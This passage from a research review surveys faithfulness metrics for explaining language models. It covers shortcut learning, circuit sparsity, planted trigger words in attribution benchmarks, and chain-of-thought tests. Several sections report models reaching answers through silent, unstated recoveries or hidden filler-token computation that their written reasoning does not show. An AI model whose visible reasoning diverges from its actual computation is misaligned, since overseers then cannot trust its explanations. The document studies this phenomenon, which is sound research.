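The best general argument that shortcuts are concentrated comes from research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that reduce their training error. If a misleading cue is easier to learn than the real task, the network learns the cue. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues with coining the term "shortcut learning" in 2020, and Shah and colleagues with tracing the problem to simplicity bias the same year.

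*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies this to language models. A model can often predict the next word in several ways, for example from a familiar phrase, the topic or the meaning of the passage. Once it recognizes the phrase, its error drops, even if it has not learned the deeper features. The paper recommends showing the model difficult examples more often.

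*When Data Imbalance Helps* describes a case in which a model overcomes its bias toward a shortcut after learning the shortcut well. Once the model gets the examples that fit the shortcut right, those examples contribute little to further training. The few examples that contradict the shortcut then have more influence, which can be enough for a capable model to learn the real task.

According to *Position* (2026), an essay on studying models during training, image classifiers and similar networks first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then correlations between pairs of features, and only later more complicated patterns. Very early in training, language models' predictions follow the overall frequency of single words, and the models soon develop a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent words. *Position* cautions that networks might simply prefer patterns common in their data,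 which also tend to be simple.

However, a simple feature need not be concentrated. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs by their average brightness, because most of the wolves stood in snow. This feature is very simple, and it is a difference between class averages, the type that networks learn first. But every pixel contributes equally to it, so deleting a few pixels would hardly change the answer, and the shortcut would get poor deletion scores. In the parity problem, by contrast, the answer depends on only three of the 40 inputs, yet the network took a long time to learn it. Simplicity bias therefore gives us reason to expect shortcuts that are easy to learn, but they may depend on one part of the input or on all of it.

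### How concentrated language models are

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about ordinary language models. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, averaging 20 words. For each fragment, they worked backward from the output through the network's graph, keeping connections that carried a signal above a threshold and setting the others to zero. They then compared the reduced model's next-word probabilities with the full model's.

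The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Repeating the test at 15 thresholds gives a curve of error against the share of connections kept, and the area under this curve is the model's density on that fragment. If a few connections are enough, the error drops at once and the density is close to 0. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the density is 0.5.

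On average, the error fell roughly linearly in all 13 models. With about 30% of its connections, OLMo 2 7B could reproduce little more than its most likely next word. Density varied considerably with the text. It was higher when the next word was rare, and in some models it fell with more context. The same fragments tended to be dense across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Kervadec and colleagues warn against mapping a model's behavior onto sparse circuits, partly because a small circuit may be only one of many redundant routes to the same output.

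Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found very small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The main task was to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the scores of the two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked and set the others to their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost the whole gap, and removing those neurons from the full model eliminated most of it. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons and computes all of them at each word.

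Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a serial calculation that goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with clear meanings. When they suppressed the group of neurons for "Texas", the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

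| | Study that found dense computation | Study that found sparse computation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B |
| Task | Next word in general text | Singular or plural verb |
| Parts counted | Connections | Feed-forward neurons |
| What must stay the same | Probabilities of all possible next words | Gap between two words' scores |
| Removed parts | Set to zero | Set to their average |

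These are different quantities, so both results can be true of the same model. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 0.30, "is" 0.01, and other words the remaining 0.69, while a reduced model gives "are" 0.60 and "is" 0.02. The gap between the two verbs' scores depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which is 30 to 1 in both models, so the reduced model is perfectly faithful on the verb test. But if the probabilities of the other words all shrink in proportion, the total variation distance between the two models' predictions is (0.30 + 0.01 + 0.31)/2 = 0.31, which is a large error.

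The size of a circuit depends as much on which parts of the model are counted as on the task. When Arora and colleagues counted the outputs of the feed-forward layers instead of the neurons inside them, the circuits for the same task were about 100 times larger. When they trimmed the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep roughly 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness, so a computation can use few neurons but many connections.

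Each method also biases the result in its own direction. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of choosing connections might give lower densities, and that setting connections to zero can put a network into states it never normally enters. Arora and colleagues' neuron counts exclude the attention layers, which the researchers left intact when they removed neurons.

Neither paper compares shortcuts with correct computation. The closest evidence is that rare words require denser computation, which would support the idea that shortcuts are more concentrated if models mostly used them for easy predictions. But density correlated only weakly with the model's uncertainty (0.06 to 0.28), and a model can make an easy prediction correctly without a shortcut.

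### Models trained to be sparse

Training can make a model more concentrated. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

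They measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a fixed level, with all other nodes frozen at their average activity, and counted the connections within that set. They averaged these counts across tasks using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large circuits. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

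Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed model size, sparser weights also make the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

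In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active instead of limiting the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 feed-forward neurons in each layer but can use only eight of them at a time. To check an initial example, they examined 15 predictions and could reproduce 14 of them to at least 95% with 50 neurons or fewer; the median was 12. Restricting activity seems to require a smaller increase in model size than restricting weights. They estimate that going from 64 active neurons to eight requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide for the same performance.

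Sparse training does not remove shortcuts. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits, with only seven nodes and four connections, determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can therefore cause errors, as can a very long list, which dilutes the average. The researchers predicted these failures from the circuit and confirmed them in the full model.

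Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake. If they use the same averaging shortcut, they probably spread it over more connections, as they do with most of these tasks. The shortcut would then be concentrated in one model and more distributed in another, depending on how each was trained.

### Right and wrong answers in the same model

The most direct test of the premise is to compare good and bad computation within one model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for six open models, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts. But adding "not" shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time, so some part of each model was processing it.

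In the two models studied more closely, attention in the middle layers built a representation of "not an amphibian" that favored answers like "mammal". Attention in later layers promoted words associated with amphibians, such as "frog", and often overrode that representation. Blocking attention from a chosen layer to the end of the network raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. This places the shortcut late in the network but doesn't show that it is concentrated, because attention was blocked in all the later layers at once.

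Narrower interventions have worked on other tasks. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports that switching off a single attention head can correct a wrong answer on problems with more reasoning steps than the model usually handles, which fits the idea that errors are concentrated. But correct reasoning can also depend on a few heads. *COMPASS* (2026) finds that many heads carry information about whether an attempt at a problem is correct, but remarkably few pass it on to the output. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), the heads that make logical decisions act as hubs, while reading the premises appears to be spread over many heads that can replace one another. A single correct deduction may therefore have both concentrated and distributed stages.

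Sign errors in mathematics give the clearest comparison. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) compares correct solutions by five models with solutions in which the same models did all the arithmetic correctly but wrote a plus where they needed a minus, or the reverse. In each model, the late layers that wrote the wrong signs also wrote the right ones. Qwen 2.5 72B has two layers that push toward a minus whichever sign is correct, and a third that can oppose them. It tends to make mistakes when nothing counters that push.

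Sign-writing was more concentrated in Llama 3.3 70B than in Phi-4. In Llama, subtracting a single pattern of activity changed the sign in 13 of 14 integration problems where the model had wrongly written a minus. The same intervention changed almost none of the signs in Phi-4, where about 15 layers write the sign redundantly. Phi-4 also favored its chosen sign by a wider margin, which may partly explain why the signs rarely changed. Sign-writing in Phi-4 is about as distributed when the sign is wrong as when it is right.

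Shortcuts therefore tend to be more concentrated than correct computation in some tasks, but not in general. This pattern is most plausible where one cue can give away the answer but a sound judgment requires the whole text, as with the actor's name in a film review. On the parity problem, the correct rule was more concentrated than the shortcut, and in the sign errors, correct and incorrect computation differed little in concentration. A test that favors concentration would give higher scores to the shortcut on the film reviews and to the correct rule on the parity problem, so this bias alone does not imply that shortcuts receive higher faithfulness scores.

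## Checking the tests against known answers

Researchers can check a faithfulness metric, or a method for producing attributions, on a model whose reasons they already know, usually because they built them in. This is easiest when one word or one component decides the answer. A method could pass many such checks and still fail on a model that weighs many cues.

### Planting a decisive word

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) taught text classifiers a shortcut and then checked whether attribution methods found it. They invented marker words, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labeled each copy by a rule about the markers. Adding these copies made the training set 20% larger. In the simplest rule, one marker determines the label. Another rule counts the marker only if a second special word is also present. In the last, the label depends on the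 order of two markers.

The trained models got at least 99.7% of new marked texts right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. So the trained models had learned the rule, and nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Each attribution method is scored on precision. If the rule uses two words, precision is the share of the method's two top-ranked words that belong to the rule. The table gives results for long film reviews, using BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network.

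| Model and attribution method | One word | Word plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The methods in the first four rows use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a word's internal representation changes. LIME fits a simple additive model to the results of many random deletions. All five methods look nearly perfect when the rule depends on a single planted word, and they differ only when it depends on two.

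None of the rules is redundant. If two markers always appeared together and each was enough to determine the label, a model could get every text right by using only one of them, and researchers could no longer tell from its accuracy which words it relied on.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to answer with one Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the trigger word "Bumfuzzle". Deleting one word at a time gave the trigger all the credit for the answer. A method based on the Shapley value gave it 67%, and integrated gradients gave it 4%. Single deletions have an advantage here because the trigger has no redundant copy.

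The perfect score also came from a badly damaged model. Training it to respond so reliably had cut its accuracy on school math problems from about 50% to 8%. In a version that kept its math ability, no method gave the trigger more than about 8% of the credit.

### Diagnosticity

Metrics need checking too, because they disagree. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give a film review for which the sufficiency score ranked LIME last among four attribution methods and another metric ranked it first. To choose between metrics, they defined diagnosticity. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction,

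D(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v).

Estimating this requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be better. Chan and colleagues had no such pairs, so they paired attributions from established methods with random numbers and assumed that the random numbers were nearly always worse. They prove that if the explanation assumed to be better in each pair is actually better with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε.

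Chan and colleagues tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of three datasets and two models. Comprehensiveness averaged 77% on BERT and 76% on a simpler network, and sufficiency averaged 74% and 75%. The worst metric, at 8% and 10%, checks only whether deleting the top word flips the label. This rarely happens under either explanation, and a tie counts as a failure. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

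The check is partly circular. One of the established methods scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the probability, and LIME also works by deletion. A metric based on deletion is likely to rate such attributions above random ones, even if deletion is a poor guide to the model's reasons. Chan and colleagues suggest using linear models in future, since their true attributions are known.

Even with true attributions, diagnosticity could not detect a bias toward concentrated models, because both explanations in a pair describe the same model. The spread and concentrated models from Edin and colleagues each have four features, which are deleted one at a time. Of the 24 possible rankings, one is the true ranking and the other 23 get a lower comprehensiveness score. Diagnosticity against random rankings is therefore 23/24, or 96%, for both models, even though their perfect explanations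 have comprehensiveness scores of 0.75 and 0.90. If all four weights were equal, every ranking would tie and diagnosticity would be zero.

### Editing facts into a model

To test metrics on explanations written in sentences, where random numbers cannot serve as the unfaithful example, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) change what a model believes in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They tell one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, so a good metric should rate it as more faithful for the first.

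The table gives the diagnosticity of five tests of written reasoning on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Test (Qwen / Gemma) | Fact check | Analogy | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
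| Inserting a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Comparing attributions for answer and reasoning | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

The paraphrasing test was the most reliable, but it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in only five of its eight results. No test did so on questions that require several facts. Those questions come closest to a judgment with many parts, but the results on them are weak evidence that the tests fail on distributed reasoning. There were only 200 such questions, the two explanations in each pair shared some steps, and Gemma's scores were on average higher on these questions than on single-fact ones.

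These scores are based on changes in the model's confidence. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the score for replacing Qwen's reasoning with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.01 on the fact check, because most pairs tied.

In the analogy task, a model can complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with "France" because Paris is the capital of France or because it is a city there. Both reasons hold in an unedited model, and this redundancy means that neither explanation is clearly unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava therefore edit the model to change some capitals, so that only the city relation supports the answer. But the edits often failed. The edited models gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the mismatched one less than half the time, so the analogy scores provide little evidence about the tests.

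Other researchers working on written reasoning skip built-in answers and use expert labels, as in *FaithCoT-Bench*.

### Building in a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits specified in advance, mostly taken from short computer programs. A tool called Tracr can turn such programs directly into network weights, but most of those weights are zero, which makes the networks unlike trained ones. Gupta and colleagues used the compiled networks as models for more realistic ones. Their training penalizes a network in three cases:

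- it gives the wrong answer
- replacing a circuit component's activity with activity from another input does not change the output as the program says it should
- replacing the activity of a component outside the circuit changes the output

They added the last penalty because, without it, components outside the circuit went on affecting the answer.

On 16 of these networks, they compared five methods for finding circuits. A greedy search that cuts connections one at a time did best, though it was statistically indistinguishable from a version of linear estimation that averages several slopes. The greedy search clearly beat a method based on masks. Earlier comparisons on hand-found circuits had shown no clear difference between those two methods.

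This training rules out backups outside the circuit. If a researcher replaced a circuit component's activity and a backup restored the original answer, the output would no longer match the program's, and the network would incur a penalty. The benchmark's model for indirect objects follows a three-step circuit and lacks the eight backup heads found in GPT-2 small. A search method can therefore do well on this model without being able to find backups. Gupta and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger models, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report the same concern about artificial circuits.

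A method can get a high faithfulness score and still do poorly on a known circuit. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, ablating each connection in turn had the best faithfulness score on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but it did worse than random rankings on the known circuit (an AUC of 0.28 against 0.44), perhaps partly because it used fewer examples.

Redundant circuits are fairly easy to build on a small scale. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with AND, OR and additive gates and used it to confirm their predictions about which searches miss the inputs to an OR gate.

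### Redundant and interacting features

For attributions, Lee and colleagues built small networks by hand, each with one type of behavior and most with ten input features. The table gives the average squared difference between each method's attributions and the benchmark's answer, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
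| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 | 3.287 |

Every method was perfect on the weighted sum, even though the sum uses ten features. Attribution methods can therefore handle computation spread over many features, as long as the effects are additive. The methods' rankings changed when features interacted. Integrated gradients beat Shapley sampling when one feature set the weight of another, but lost to it when one feature cancelled another. Redundancy was harder than conjunction only for gradient times input, and that gap disappeared in networks trained on the same data, where the error was 0.066 for both redundancy and conjunction.

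Some of these errors depend on the benchmark's convention for the order in which it removes features. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 3 for older clients and by 1 for younger ones, and an older client has a salary of 1 unit. The output is 3. The benchmark removes salary first, which brings the output to 0, and then age, which changes nothing, so it assigns 3 to salary and 0 to age. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns 2 to salary and 1 to age, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. When one feature cancels another, the benchmark uses the opposite order and removes the canceling feature first.

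Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 when measured from a starting point of (0, 0), but gives them 0 and 1 when measured from (1, 0). Each answer is correct for its starting point, so anyone building a benchmark with interactions has to choose one. Lee and colleagues offer no true attribution for logical formulas more complicated than a single AND or OR.

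Training adds another uncertainty, because a network may not learn the function that generated its data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore tests explanation methods on both the true function and models fitted to noisy samples from it. Its scenarios include features that matter only in pairs or threes, and in one scenario two features are strongly correlated. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) computes the right answer from the true function but tests a trained network's attributions, using only examples the network classifies correctly. At most six of the 20 features in its datasets matter, and the rest are noise.

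### Choosing the settings

Without a known answer, nobody can say which settings of a metric are right, so researchers can choose settings that make a particular method score best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits, replacing important pixels with either random noise or a blur, both common choices. Lower scores are better.

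| Method | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Relevance propagation goes from last place to first. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how someone who wants a method to win can search the accepted settings for the one that maximizes its score minus the sum of its rivals' scores. The settings include what replaces deleted pixels, how many pixels to delete at a time, how to normalize the attributions and how to turn the curve into one number. The experiments show that manipulation is possible, but they don't show that anyone has done it on purpose.

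As a remedy, they propose to rank methods across many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to choose a convenient setting, but it would not remove a bias that all the settings share, such as one toward models whose output drops after a few deletions.

### Overlap with the expected region

In place of a known answer, image researchers often use the region where the evidence should be. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tests this substitute on 3,064 brain scans in which radiologists had outlined a tumor. It compares an ordinary network with one trained to produce heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped.

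| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's peak lies in the tumor | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heatmap in the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved toward the tumor, but only one of the three faithfulness scores improved, while another got worse and the third stayed the same. The study covers one dataset, one network design and one heatmap method, which is enough to show that heatmaps can overlap more with the tumor without consistently scoring better on faithfulness.

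Earlier work had found that the tumor types in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the scan. For pituitary tumors, both networks were more than 94% accurate, yet less than 6% of the heatmap fell on the tumor. If the networks do use the surroundings, an accurate heatmap will highlight them, which lowers its overlap score. Scoring by overlap therefore penalizes correct explanations of any model that uses evidence outside the tumor outline, whether that evidence is a shortcut or useful context.

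### Whether validation favors concentrated cases

In language models, the known answers have mostly been concentrated in one or two planted words, one changed fact, or a circuit without backups. Cases with many small contributions or true redundancy come mainly from tiny hand-built networks. To that extent, validation is skewed toward concentrated cases. This affects results, since methods that score the same with one planted word score differently with two.

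This may have led researchers to adopt metrics that favor concentrated models, but that remains a conjecture. None of these benchmarks compares a metric's scores for correct explanations of two trained language models that differ mainly in how concentrated they are. Chan and colleagues recommended the comprehensiveness metric based on pairs of explanations in which neither was known to be correct.

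Researchers could make the missing comparison using the method of Bastings and colleagues. They could insert eleven markers into each text, make each one red or blue at random, and let the majority color set the label. If a model ignored one marker, the other ten would be tied in about 25% of texts. The model could only guess the label of those texts, so its accuracy could not exceed 88%. A model with near-perfect accuracy must therefore use all eleven markers. Researchers could then compare the scores of the correct explanation for this model with the scores of the correct explanation for a model that relies on a single marker.

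## Cutting written reasoning short and inserting errors

Four of the five tests of written reasoning that Zaman and Srivastava checked come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues asked whether a language model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand. They damaged or reworded the reasoning, had the model answer again, and compared the answers.

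One of their illustrations is the question of what 5! equals. The model writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that the product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120. The four tests change this text as follows:

- Early answering cuts the text after the opening line and asks for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes changes the product to 100 and lets the model write the rest.
- Paraphrasing rewords the opening lines and lets the model continue.
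- The filler test replaces all the reasoning with rows of dots.

Early answering and adding mistakes test for post-hoc reasoning, so a changed answer counts as evidence of faithfulness. Paraphrasing would lower accuracy if the exact wording carried hidden information. The filler test checks whether a longer text helps only by letting the model do more computation.

### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues gave eight multiple-choice tasks to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each sample short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full text. They plotted this match rate against the share of the text kept, and the score is the area between the resulting curve and the line at 100%. A larger area means the answer depended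 more on the later sentences.

For example, suppose a three-sentence text gives match rates of 40% with no sentences, 60% with one, 90% with two and 100% with all three. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area over the curve of 0.27. The score for adding mistakes is calculated the same way, using the position of the mistake instead of the position of the cut.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
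|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

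The scores did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the model relied on its written reasoning more than it did on most tasks, but gained only one point of accuracy from it. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning, so reasoning could add at most about four points.

The score also depends on how an argument is built. Suppose a model answers "no" by default and then reads eleven reasons, all in favor of "yes". If it follows the majority of the reasons it has read so far, its answer stops changing after one sentence and the area is 0.05. Another model works through an eleven-step calculation whose result appears only in the last step, and its area is 0.95. Both models take their answer entirely from the text, but the one that weighs many reasons scores close to zero.

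Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and filler did not improve it. The filler result no longer holds for newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had warned against extending it to larger models. The online post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer without reasoning, filler raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, so such a model can do useful work that does not appear in its text.

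Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how often the answer changes when the model reasons first instead of answering directly, a measure that takes less compute. On seven of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may do better with a smaller model.

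### Three ways for an answer to survive

A model can give the same answer after its written reasoning is cut short or altered because it never used the reasoning, because it used it but could have answered without it, or because it noticed the error and corrected it. Suppose a question asks what Mia pays for five pens at $4 each and a $7 notebook. The correct reasoning is 5 × 4 = 20 and 20 + 7 = 27, but a researcher changes the first result to 24, which leads to $31. The table shows how four imaginary models respond to this test and two others.

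| What the model does | Error inserted | No reasoning | Question hidden, reasoning intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the text | $27 | $27 | No answer |
| Uses the text, but can also do the whole sum directly | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| Needs the text, but checks each line | $27 | Wrong | $27 |
| Needs the text and copies from it | $31 | Wrong | $27 |

The model that can do the sum directly keeps its own result when the written reasoning gives a different one. The model that checks the reasoning can do only one line at a time, but that is enough to catch the error in 5 × 4 = 24. Both get the same result on the error test as the model that ignores the text. The test counts only the copying model as faithful, although it is the only one that charges Mia the wrong amount.

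The other columns differ between the models, so a combination of tests is more informative than any single test. Lanham and colleagues intended their tests to be used together. However, their comparison of model sizes used only the answers with and without reasoning, which cannot distinguish a model that ignores its written reasoning from one that uses it but could also reach the answer without it.

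Researchers disagree about how to score a model that corrects errors in its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls giving the right answer despite a wrong chain "perhaps the preferred behavior" but still classes it as unfaithful. The definition of faithfulness in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) allows a model to correct earlier steps deliberately. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) damages reasoning much as Lanham and colleagues did, but reports the recovery rate as a success rate.

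A model may also follow an inserted error because it fails to correct mistakes in its own answers. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model corrects a user who claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but lets the same mistake stand when researchers put it into the model's own answer. A test that rewards dependence on the text would give the model a higher score for this failure.

### Unfaithfulness and accuracy

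Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of public models. They noticed that a weak model may keep its answer only because it favors one letter. If it always picks option A, reasoning will seem to make no difference. They therefore shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same letter:

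normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

Normalizing removed most of the small models' apparent unfaithfulness. The larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful than the smaller ones, but normalized unfaithfulness also rose with accuracy. A linear fit to accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in unfaithfulness before normalization (R² = 0.025) and 74% after. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning, and they advise against measuring faithfulness by whether the answer changes.

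Part of that correlation may come from the formula. Suppose two models both keep their answer on 80% of four-option questions. One always picks A when it answers directly, so shuffling the options never changes its letter, and its normalized score is 0.8/1 = 0.8. The other always answers correctly, so its letter stays the same only when shuffling leaves the right option in the same place, which happens a quarter of the time. Its normalized score is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, which makes the accurate model look four times as unfaithful even though the raw scores are equal.

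Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may hold in their weights the knowledge that the reasoning spells out, so they would answer correctly with or without it, like the model that can do Mia's sum directly.

### Open and silent recoveries

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) started from math word problems that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had each solved with valid reasoning. They changed a number in the reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They then read the responses by hand to find out how the models recovered from the errors.

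The researchers called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error. In practice, they also counted responses that redid the calculation or gave the correct value immediately after the error without comment. They called a recovery unfaithful if the right answer appeared with no visible correction or after incoherent text. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when the researchers raised a calculated number by 1 or 101.

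| Model and size of error | Answer changed | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 1 | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4, 101 | 2% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 1 | 32% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 101 | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B, 101 | 21% | 7% | 72% |

A test that measures only whether the answer changed would rank Llama as the most faithful model and GPT-4 as the least, for both sizes of error. But GPT-4 made most of its corrections where a reader could see them, and Llama made very few.

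How often GPT-4 recovered from errors also depended on the text. On GSM8K, it recovered from 95% of miscopied numbers, which it could check against an earlier line or the question, and from 79% of wrong calculations. When the wrong result appeared twice, it recovered only 26% of the time. A model that ignored its reasoning would have recovered equally often in all three cases.

Instructions had some effect on how openly models corrected themselves. When the prompt told Claude to notice and fix mistakes, its faithful recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%. Randomly replacing ten characters of the earlier text raised Claude's total recoveries from 70% to 99%, and nearly all of them were silent.

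Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, because the same change to the text affected them differently. But larger errors increased both kinds in Llama, so the two may share part of a mechanism.

### Reasoning models

Newer reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought, also correct errors silently. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, the R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they corrected the reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected its reasoning more often, in 43% of responses, and recovered silently in 20%.

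Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorized the answers or were ignoring the damaged text and solving the problem again. Silent recovery persisted on newly written problems, which the models could not have memorized. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question and left the models only the damaged reasoning. At least some of the recoveries must therefore have used the text.

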